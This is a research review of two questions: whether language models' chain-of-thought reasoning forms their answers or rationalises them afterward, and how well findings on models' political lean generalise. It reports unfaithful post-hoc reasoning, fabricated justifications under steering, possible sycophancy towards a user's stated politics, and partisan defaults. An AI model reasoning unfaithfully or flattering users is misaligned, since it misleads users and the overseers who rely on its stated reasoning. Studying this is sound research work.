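When a model writes an argument for rehabilitation and then rejects "an eye for an eye", the argument may have led to the answer. The model might also have rejected the statement without the argument, which would make the argument a post-hoc rationalisation. The text would look the same in both cases, so researchers use tests that don't depend on how convincing the reasoning sounds.

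| Test | If reasoning forms the answer | If reasoning justifies a settled answer |
|---|---|---|
| Compare answers with and without reasoning | Answers often differ | Answers mostly stay the same |
| Read the model's activations before it starts to reason | They predict the answer poorly | They predict the answer well |
| Remove or replace the reasoning | The answer changes with it | The answer stays the same |

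Most of this research concerns facts, refusals and stereotypes. Both explanations could also be true of one model, which might reach its answer to an easy question before writing any reasoning but use the reasoning to work out a hard one.

### Plausible reasons for contradictory answers

People suspect that models rationalise partly because models sometimes contradict themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In the example printed in the paper, its stated reason was instead that "south of" has little meaning for places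 on different continents.

The full test had 4,834 such pairs, and 15 models answered each question ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if a model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. The share of unfaithful pairs was 13.5 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's share was 1.84 per cent without extended thinking and 0.04 per cent with it.

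Even with these low rates, reasoning may not have produced the answer in all the other cases, because the test detects rationalisation only when it leads to a contradiction. A model whose correct answer was fixed in advance would also pass. Arcuschin and colleagues accept that reversing a question may change which facts a model recalls, although their probes found part of the lean towards yes or no before any reasoning began. The rate was higher in the base model Llama 3.1 70B (3.25 per cent) than in the instruct model Llama 3.3 70B (2.09 per cent), so post-training can't be the only source of the problem.

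*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote when they reached opposite answers to the same factual question. These pairs of texts scored 0.78 for similarity, compared with 0.82 for pairs that reached the same answer and 0.14 for pairs on unrelated questions. The similarity is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it seems, because such measures mostly pick up a shared topic, and essays for and against rent control would also score as similar.

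### Answers with and without reasoning

The closest comparison to political opinion is a study of moral judgements. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 scenarios, some on policy questions such as predictive policing and encryption backdoors. Each model answered each scenario three times with thinking on and three times with it off or at its lowest setting. The majority verdict differed between the two settings in about 25 of 499 comparisons.

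| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Stated ethical framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

In every model, thinking changed the framework used to justify the verdict (such as utilitarian or duty-based) more often than the verdict itself. Rationalisation would produce this pattern, but so would chance, since the models chose from six frameworks and only two verdicts. The framework also varied more than the verdict when Madur repeated a prompt. Claude's 33 tokens of reasoning are hardly enough to test whether long reasoning matters.

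On the 21 scenarios where the models disagreed without thinking, the average number of model pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking. The increase was not significant after Madur corrected for multiple tests. Some increase was likely even if thinking had no effect, because Madur selected these scenarios for their initial disagreement.

Reasoning changed more answers in a study of refusals, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), which sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without from four open reasoning models. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful or harmless. Where thinking changed the outcome, it didn't make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Three models complied more often with both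 kinds, and the fourth refused more of both.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested whether reasoning helps models resist irrelevant influences. Each of its 30 decisions came in a control version and a version with a manipulation, such as an irrelevant number that might pull an estimate towards it. The bias score was

s = k × (average answer with the manipulation − average control answer) / (n − 1)

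where n is the number of answer options and k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score means a shift in the direction typical of people. On an 11-point scale, a shift from 4 to 6 in that direction scores 0.2. Across 12,350 calls to seven models, the size of the bias was 0.031 higher in reasoning models than in their quick-answer counterparts, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.010 to 0.074. That is no reliable difference, and the bias did not reliably shrink when a model reasoned for longer. Telling models to restate the irrelevant number before answering reduced its influence on all five questions that used one, although five questions are too few to be sure.

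Reasoning has a clearer effect when the model can decline to choose. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions that lacked the information needed to answer them. The options were a gender stereotype, its opposite and a choice such as "Cannot be determined", which was always correct. The table shows how often models abstained, with examples of both increases and decreases.

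| Model | Question set | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | BBQ | 43% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | BBQ | 64% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | StereoSet | 82% | 75% |
| QwQ, a reasoning model | SocioEconomicQA | 85% | 68% |

Pearman and colleagues classified the behaviours in the models' reasoning and found that only acknowledging that there was too little information was associated with the unbiased answer. Reasoning therefore reduced stereotyping mainly by leading models to abstain, and it sometimes increased stereotyping. On StereoSet, Llama abstained more often with reasoning, but its preference for stereotypes over their opposites rose from 0.15 to 0.20. The researchers also conclude from probes that gender bias remains inside the models. But they trained those probes to predict the answer the model would choose, so a successful probe doesn't show a hidden bias behind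 an unbiased answer.

If reasoning makes a political answer more neutral, it may have made the model less likely to pick a side without changing which side it would pick. In a forced-choice test, reasoning can also change the answer for reasons unrelated to what the options say. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that having models explain their reasoning before answering often strengthened their preference for options in certain positions in the list. In Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate of this preference rose from 0.17 to 2.63.

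In politics, Debevc and colleagues found that Qwen 3 moved only slightly to the left on economic issues when it used its thinking mode. In *PoliticsBench*, models became more committed as a scenario went on but "rarely actually change their minds". Both results fit rationalisation, but an unchanged answer is weak evidence for it, because a model that forms its opinion by reasoning can reach the same answer it would have given without reasoning.

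### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Probes can test more directly whether a model has settled on an answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the activations of five small instruct models just before they began to reason about yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations separately for questions that the model went on to answer yes and no, and subtracted one average from the other:

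w = average for "yes" − average for "no"

The more closely a new question's activations point in the direction w, the higher the probe's score, and a higher score predicts a "yes." The researchers measured the probe's performance with the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question gets a higher score than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Task | Average change in accuracy with reasoning | AUC before reasoning |
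|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | +9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 |
| Spotting anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |
| Whether behaviour is socially acceptable | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 |

The probes worked least well on logic, where the models often needed to reason. They were almost perfect on social acceptability, the task most like giving an opinion.

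An accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because the probe might only detect the topic. If a model always calls theft unacceptable, a probe can predict its answer by recognising that the question is about theft. Cox and colleagues therefore added or subtracted w from the activations while the model wrote. This reversed answers more often than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer, and in one case a model supported its answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true facts and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them.

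However, steering continued throughout the reasoning, so it may have changed the answer by changing the argument. It also had little effect in the one reasoning model the team tested. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *Therefore I am. I Think*, where reasoning models had to decide whether to use an external tool. Steering reversed 7 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

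Ri and colleagues could predict refusals from the activations at the first token of thinking, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. They also cut the thinking off at various points and sampled eight responses from each. If a share q of these are refusals, their variation is

4q(1 − q)

which is 1 when half are refusals and 0 when all the responses agree. On average, it was already below 0.2 after the first fifth of the thinking, about what one would expect if 19 in 20 responses agreed. Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome, even when the text seemed to go back and forth. This doesn't rule out that the first fifth of the reasoning was decisive.

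A model may settle on an answer while reading the prompt, before it writes any reasoning. In the refusal study, the signal was weak for most of the user's request and rose sharply near the end of the input. The wording of a question, or a sign of who is asking, could therefore determine the answer that the model then defends in its reasoning.

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, provide evidence that written reasoning can justify an answer already settled. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as that an expert favoured option A. Probes applied before the reasoning predicted whether a model would switch to the suggested answer about as well as another model did after reading the finished reasoning. The hints changed more answers to commonsense questions than to algebra problems. Sycophancy towards a user who claims to be a conservative could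 work the same way, with the user's identity settling the answer and the reasoning never mentioning it.

### Replacing the reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before writing its reasoning, removing the reasoning should rarely change the answer. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20 per cent of the answers changed. But when they inserted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half its answers on the anachronisms task, which hardly required reasoning. A model may therefore not need its reasoning to reach an answer, yet still change that answer when someone replaces the reasoning with a bad argument.

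Removing reasoning also disrupts the model's usual format. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models deciding whether to intervene and found that cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions. Replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the originals, so the content had a modest influence.

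*MoReBench* (2025) ran the test closest to the one needed for political opinions. Experts in moral philosophy wrote arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions in 30 dilemmas. The researchers inserted these arguments into the models' thinking and recorded how often the models' choices changed.

| Model listed | Expert argument against the model's choice | Expert argument for the model's choice |
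|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.3% | 9.6% |

The experiment's description names a Qwen model where the results list GPT-5 mini, so it is unclear which model the middle row refers to. Still, the contrast is far too large for the change of author alone to explain. The content of the reasoning can determine a model's moral choice, at least when the model did not write it.

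Other models and tasks give less consistent results. *RFEval* (2026) also inserted reasoning that argued for a different answer. In the GPT-OSS models and Magistral Small, the later reasoning often changed position while the final answer stayed the same.

The results of these tests are easier to reconcile if we separate the reasoning a model tends to write from its tendency to follow that reasoning:

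P(answer) = sum over possible reasoning of P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose a model argues for a wealth tax 95 per cent of the time and against it 5 per cent of the time, and its answer agrees with its argument in 90 per cent of cases. It will support the tax with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Replacing its usual argument with an opposing one would reverse most of its answers, but the model would rarely write the opposing argument on its own. The reasoning therefore affects the answer, even though the model's existing tendency largely determines which reasoning it writes.

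Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found evidence of this bias in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how strongly a model held its initial belief by the entropy of its answer probabilities without reasoning, scaled from 0 (certain) to 1 (evenly divided). With two options, probabilities of 95 and 5 per cent give an entropy of 0.29, and 55 and 45 per cent give 0.99.

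In the main analysis, which tested Mistral 7B on commonsense questions, the model usually kept its initial belief after reasoning when that belief was strong, whether it was right or wrong. The model also wrote shorter reasoning in these cases and gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options. When its initial belief was weak, its answer changed more often and depended more on the quality of the reasoning. Whether reasoning forms or justifies an answer may therefore depend on the question as well as the model.

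Reasoning can also change what a model does by making it apply a view it already has. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied situations in which models acted against moral judgements they had already expressed. After thinking about what was at stake, Llama 3.1 made about 30 per cent as many objectionable choices as it did after a non-moral task of the same length. For Olmo 3, the figure was about 72 per cent.

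### How far the results apply to political opinions

No published study seems to have probed for a model's own political answer before it reasons, or replaced the reasoning behind such an answer. The partisan direction that Tam found separates Republican from Democratic text, which is different from predicting what the model is about to answer.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025), in *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, examined how models reason about political opinions when they answer Pew survey questions for a group, such as liberals. They showed the reasoning to another model, without naming the group separately, and checked whether that model could work out the answer.

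| Model | Answers recovered from the reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, no further training | 79.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on written explanations | 94.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, rewarded for correct answers | 70.3% |

The rewarded version predicted the groups' answers best, so its low figure doesn't mean its reasoning was useless. Zhang and colleagues read 20 similar failures on a set of moral questions. In all 20, the reasoning covered more than one perspective, which made the final choice harder to guess.

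The 94.6 per cent figure is more revealing. Some of the explanations used for training were rationalisations, because whenever GPT-4.1 mini chose the wrong answer, the researchers had it write a justification for the right one. Liu and colleagues likewise gave GPT-5.4 each party's majority answer and had it write 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning leading to that answer. They used this text in fine-tuning and DPO. Because a model can learn to write such reasoning from examples in which the answer came first, a close fit between its reasoning and its political answers is not evidence that the reasoning produced them.

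The results on factual questions are harder to apply to politics because political questions of opinion have no correct answer. When reasoning improves a model's accuracy on logic problems, it must have affected the answers. If a model switches from opposing a wealth tax to supporting it after reasoning, the reasoning may have contributed to the switch, but there is no accuracy score to confirm this.

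Contradictions are also harder to identify in political answers. One of two places must be further south, so a model that denies it of both has contradicted itself. But a model can consistently deny both that taxes are too high and that they are too low, because they could be about right. Rationalisation is easier to hide in a political argument too. A false claim about Lionel Messi is easy to catch, but an argument about immigration can mislead with only true statements by leaving out everything that favours the other side.

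The evidence on refusals is most relevant to political neutrality. A model trained not to take sides on abortion could detect the topic and select a balanced answer before it writes any reasoning.

The tests on moral dilemmas and social acceptability are a better guide to how reasoning affects the side a model takes on a political issue than those on geography or logic. Together with the work on initial beliefs, they suggest that reasoning will mostly defend a model's usual position on familiar issues where the model leans strongly to one side. Reasoning should affect the model's position more on obscure or new proposals. This is a prediction from tests on other subjects, mostly in small models, and not a finding about political opinions.

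Moral language in a model's written reasoning is poor evidence of whether that reasoning formed the opinion or justified it afterward. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) argues that appeals to universal principles may be a style that models acquire in post-training rather than a record of deliberation. Forming an opinion and justifying it may be hard to separate even in people. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that being rational means meeting a community's standards of justification. If so, giving reasons that others accept is a large part of reasoning about values.

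Researchers can still test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They could take a policy on which the model has a steady stance, replace its reasoning with an equally good argument for the other side, and count how often the answer changes. They would also need to count how often the model writes such an argument on its own.

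## How far findings carry over to other models, languages and countries

The claim that language models lean left covers untested models as well as the ones researchers have tested. To justify it, researchers would need to find the lean in models of different sizes, from different developers, and in different languages and countries. They would also need models that count as separate pieces of evidence, and these are harder to find than one might expect.

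### Size

*Large Means Left* makes the clearest claim about size. The researchers gave seven open models 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, Germany's official voting-advice site, for the 2025 federal election. The models answered yes, neutral or no, first in German and then in English. Their agreement with each party was

agreement = average over the statements of (1 − |party's answer − model's answer| / 2)

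where yes counts as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2. The researchers then divided the seats of an imaginary parliament between five parties in proportion to the model's agreement with each. The model's score is the average position of these seats on a line from −1 (the left-wing Die Linke) to 1 (the far-right AfD).

| Parameters | Models | Average distance left of centre |
|---|---|---|
| 7–8 billion | Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral | 9% |
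| 32 billion | DeepSeek-R1, S1 | 14% |
| 70 billion | Llama 2, Llama 3 | 22% |

Part of this increase comes from Mistral, which answered "neutral" to all but three of the English statements. A neutral answer earns half a point with every party that takes a side, so a model that is always neutral scores close to zero. Applying the researchers' method to their published party scores gives about 4 per cent for Mistral and 12 per cent for the two small Llama models. The large Llama models were still further left than the small ones, at 22 per cent, but the 32-billion-parameter models were barely further left than the small Llamas. The effect of size is also hard to separate from that of model family, since both of the largest models are Llamas and both of the middle-sized ones are fine-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5.

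Gurgurov and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse, which is made by the Canadian company Cohere. This helps separate the effect of size from differences between families. They gave the Political Compass Test to seven models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, in 14 languages and with 11 wordings of the instruction. In all three families, the larger models generally scored further left and more libertarian.

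Faulborn and colleagues, by contrast, found that model size had little effect. The models they tested answered mostly in free text, whereas the Compass and the Wahl-O-Mat use fixed options, so this difference in format may explain some of the disagreement.

Debevc and colleagues also found a stronger left lean in larger models and none in their smallest. A small model can look centrist because it answers at random, so larger models may score further left partly because they understand the questions and answer consistently. If so, the lean should stop growing once models can do this reliably, and there would be no reason to expect the largest commercial models to lean even further left.

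### Developer

*PoliticsBench* tested whether models from different developers share the lean, using role-play instead of a questionnaire. Eight models went through 20 four-stage scenarios, such as a plan for a halfway house in the neighbourhood, with the pressure increasing at each stage. Three judge models, from the Grok, GPT and Claude families, rated the answers on ten traits, including egalitarianism and respect for tradition. A weighted sum of the ratings gave a score from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal).

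Seven of the models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1, from Elon Musk's company xAI, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero. The paper also gives two other overall scores for Grok, −17.8 and −22.7, so the size of the gap between Grok and the other models is uncertain.

The centre of the scale is uncertain too. The researchers had the judges score three sample answers. The left-wing answer averaged 50, the right-wing one −62 and the balanced one 15.5. If the balanced answer marks the centre, Grok leans right and Claude, at 25, leans only slightly left. But if the centre is halfway between the two partisan answers, at −6, Grok is centrist. In either case, Grok is to the right of the other seven models.

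Those seven models did not take the left-wing side on every issue. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage, DeepSeek opposed a carbon tax, and no model supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

Two European studies also found that Grok differs from other models. According to *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 Swedish political issues. They classified the 148,000 texts the models produced as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions. Five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics, while Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. For *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (2026), Fratzscher had five chatbots judge which German party would govern most effectively. SuperGrok,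 a version of Grok, chose the AfD on almost half of the economic and social indicators, relying mainly on the AfD's own material. Fratzscher suspects deliberate distortion, but a poor choice of sources could have a similar effect.

Grok does not stand out on every test, however. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* placed 66 models, including Grok 4.20, close together and to the left of the average Swiss parliamentarian. On real Swiss referenda, Grok 4.20 voted no on 91 per cent of the proposals with a progressive aim and 94 per cent of those with a conservative one. This looks more like resistance to change than a right-wing position. Findings about Grok therefore apply only to the version and kind of test used.

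DeepSeek's models differ from the others mainly on one subject. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* used 300 prompts about international politics, covering countries such as China, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Its bias score was

bias = 0.45 × P / √2 + 0.25 × (1 − T) + 0.25 × |S| + 0.05 × (1 − O)

The score combines an answer's distance from the political centre (P), how closely it addresses the prompt (T), its emotional tone (S) and its objectivity (O), so an answer can score high for being off-topic or enthusiastic. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.359 and Claude Sonnet scored lowest, but only a little over a third of the gap between them comes from political distance. The rest comes mostly from R1's ready-made replies about China, which were upbeat and often did not address the question. DeepSeek Chat answered only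 38 of the 300 prompts, and its refusals also covered Russia, Iran, India and the United States.

The study links this behaviour to a Chinese regulation that requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to harm the nation's image. If that is right, the result should carry over to other services under the same law, but it is weak evidence of how DeepSeek's models answer questions on taxes or abortion. On the Swiss questionnaire, which was not about China, a model's country of origin did not predict its position.

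### Language

In the German study, the models leaned slightly further left in English (15 per cent) than in German (13.5 per cent). They also gave about seven more neutral answers each in German. The two Llama 3 models gave more than 20 neutral answers in German and none in English, so the language affected how often they took a side as well as which side they took.

Gurgurov and colleagues found that models, especially larger ones, had some of their most left-libertarian scores in English. Scores generally moved left as models grew, but often not in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish or Persian. The small Aya model scored on the authoritarian right in Turkish.

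Missing answers may explain some of these differences. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.3 unusable answers in Russian and 0.5 in English. These figures are counts according to the heading of the results table, which would make 29.3 almost half of the 62 propositions, but percentages according to the text. Either way, a questionnaire with many missing answers will tend to score close to the centre if missing answers count as zero.

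In larger models, more pairs of languages had significantly different scores. For social views, 28 of the 91 possible pairs differed significantly in the smaller Aya model and 53 in the larger one, even though the larger model's scores were closer together. This can happen because even a small gap between languages is statistically detectable when a model's answers vary less with wording.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) compared free text written by 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, the model wrote ten texts in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response to a neutral request. A probe trained to separate the two sides then placed the neutral texts between them on a scale from −1 to 1. The average position of the neutral texts is the model's "neutral point" on that topic in that language.

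| Source of variation | Share of the systematic variation | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| Language, including its interaction with topic | 62% | about 7.4% |
| Topic | 26% | about 3.1% |
| Model and its interactions | 12% | about 1.4% |
| Differences between texts within a combination | – | 88% |

The choice of language mattered about five times as much as the choice of model, but both mattered much less than the prompt. The prompt's 88 per cent share hardly changed when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, so most of it comes from the wording of the request. After correction for noise, changing the language moved the neutral point by 0.284 and changing the model moved it by 0.085. Replacing one phrase with a near-synonym, such as "about" with "regarding", moved it by 0.163. All the models received the same translated phrases, so some of the language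 effect may come from the translations.

Although the choice of model had only a small effect, the 11 models may still differ in their politics, because each model's neutral point is measured against its own arguments for and against. If one model's arguments and neutral texts were all further right than another's, the two could still have the same neutral point. The measure shows whether a model is consistent across languages, not where it stands politically.

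A second part of *Clash of Languages* comes closer to measuring a slant. Amayuelas and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash grade 12,318 pairs of texts, each with one text for a position and one against it, using a procedure similar to Anthropic's. It rated 14.5 per cent of the pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60 to 75 per cent of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82 per cent on every other topic. For all 11 models, the better text in an uneven pair was usually the one in favour of the position, for example in support of environmental policies. The overall rate of even-handedness differed when two other models did the grading, but the same topics scored lowest.

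Language makes much less difference in some leading models. On the Swiss referenda, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh 98 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 94 per cent of the time. Mistral Large did so only half the time. It supported 17 per cent of the proposals in German and 82 per cent in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42 per cent of the Romansh questions.

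### Country

Both the questions and the meaning of "left" change from one country to another. Public healthcare divides American parties much more than Danish ones, so an answer supporting it can count as left-wing in the United States and ordinary in Denmark.

In February and March 2026, Danish researchers tested models behind several popular chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They used statements from candidate tests, which match Danish voters with candidates, to place the models on an economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian one. According to *Researchers*, the University of Copenhagen's summary of the study, every model was at the centre or left of it, close to parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative. The left lean on questionnaires therefore carried over to Denmark, but only loosely, since that description also covers models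 with no lean.

The researchers then built imaginary voters from real candidates' answers and had chatbots recommend a party to each. The chatbots recommended the left-wing Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance too often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as their first choice. The recommendations were uneven but did not favour either the left or the right.

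Party recommendations in other countries were also uneven. In the Netherlands, dig.watch's *Dutch watchdog warns AI chatbots threaten election integrity* reports that more than half of the data authority's tests ended with a recommendation for either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. Chatbots rarely mentioned the centre-right CDA, even to users whose answers matched it. In Japan, Miyazaki and Hall found a pull towards the Communist Party.

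A possible reason is that models have learned much more about some parties than others. The University of Copenhagen notes that most chatbots were trained mainly on English-language, often American, sources, so it is unclear how much they have learned about Danish politics. A model could then give its usual answer to a question about taxes but match a voter to the wrong party. Findings about a model's stances are therefore more likely to carry over to a new country than findings about which party it recommends.

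Even within one country, the result depends on the test. When eight leading models voted on the Swiss referenda, their agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, and their agreement with the centre-right FDP was 6 points lower. Some of the drop comes from replacing four answer options with two, but that doesn't explain why agreement fell so much more for the Social Democrats than for the FDP. How far left a model scored on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

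### Why many models can amount to few

A study of 66 models seems much stronger than a study of eight. But if the models are similar because they share training material, each new one adds little evidence. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case, in which all n models have the same correlation ρ with one another:

effective number of models = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between models, is zero, 66 models count as 66 independent ones. With an invented value of 0.5, they count as 66 / 33.5, or about two. Eight models would also count as just under two, so testing 58 more would make almost no difference. The real value for political answers is unknown because developers do not disclose enough about their training data.

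Shared web text is one likely reason that political leanings are correlated across models. Ceron and colleagues compared public corpora filtered by different teams and found that the corpora had nearly identical political profiles. If other developers start from similar text, a lean that appears in ten of their models may have a single cause.

Models also learn from other models' outputs. The Llama and Qwen models that Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned on WildChat learned from GPT-3.5's responses. The DeepSeek comparison includes a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. Its average distance from the political centre was 0.40, between R1's 0.52 and Claude Opus's 0.34. The comparison did not include the same Llama model without this training, so it can't show how much R1's outputs contributed to the score.

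Samples of models can also include near-duplicates. Two of the seven left-leaning models in *PoliticsBench* are versions of one Qwen model, with scores of 25.7 and 26.1. *Large Means Left* compared S1 with DeepSeek-R1 to test whether an American and a Chinese model differ, but both developers had built on Qwen 2.5, so similar scores are weak evidence about the effect of national origin.

The Swiss study handled duplicates better. It grouped the 66 models into 27 families and reached the same conclusions using one average per family. This corrects for similarity within families but not between them. The leading models from 19 families scored 92.3 per cent for agreement with one another, compared with 88.6 per cent for members of the same Swiss party. This is consistent with shared training, but mild answers also raise the agreement score. Two respondents lose only a quarter of a point if they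 choose "rather yes" and "rather no", but a whole point if they choose a firm "yes" and a firm "no". Models will therefore also appear more alike if they give milder answers than politicians.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* argues that the similarity between Chinese and Western models counts against pretraining data as the cause of their political lean. This would follow only if the two groups had learned from different text, because pretraining on much the same web pages would also make them similar. Shared post-training methods, such as training on another assistant's answers, would have the same effect, so agreement between models doesn't show which stage of training produced the lean.

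Researchers can find out whether the chatbots people use today lean left by testing the most popular ones, and it makes no difference why those are alike. Whether models are independent of one another does matter for claims about causes and about future models. If a lean comes from one shared source, a developer who stops using that source could produce a model without the lean.

### From small open models to leading commercial systems

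Much of the evidence about causes comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters, because researchers can inspect their weights, compare the models with their base versions and train them further. The leading commercial systems of late 2026 differ from these models in ways that affect political answers. Developers train many of them to be even-handed, and the finished products may add a system prompt, web search and written reasoning.

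The Swiss study excluded four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused 84 per cent. Its finding that all 66 models leaned left therefore applies only to models that answered most of the questions.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes the most recent test, in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 per cent. GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so it was not simply picking the likely winner.

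This is strong evidence that recent models can still have a partisan default when they have to choose, and that the default depends on the developer. But OpenAI objected that the researchers used its interface for programmers, which it said does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The result also doesn't show how often GPT would take a side without being told to. In the Swedish study, where the tasks were closer to ordinary use, GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced.

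| Finding | Evidence from commercial models tested in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answers to questionnaires lean left | Repeated in Switzerland; centre or left in Denmark |
| Forced choices favour the left | GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats, but Grok 4.7 chose Republicans |
| Answers change with the language | Repeated, mostly in smaller commercial models; much weaker in GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Larger models lean further left | Hard to test, because developers rarely disclose model sizes |
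| Instruct models lean further left than their base versions | Outsiders cannot test this without the base versions |

The findings that outside researchers have reproduced on commercial models are about the models' answers. Experiments that compare training stages are much harder for them to reproduce, because they need base versions, training data or internal activations that companies do not usually release. Developers could run these experiments on their own models, but until one publishes the results, explanations of a commercial model's political or cultural lean rest partly on the assumption that its training works like that of a much smaller open model.
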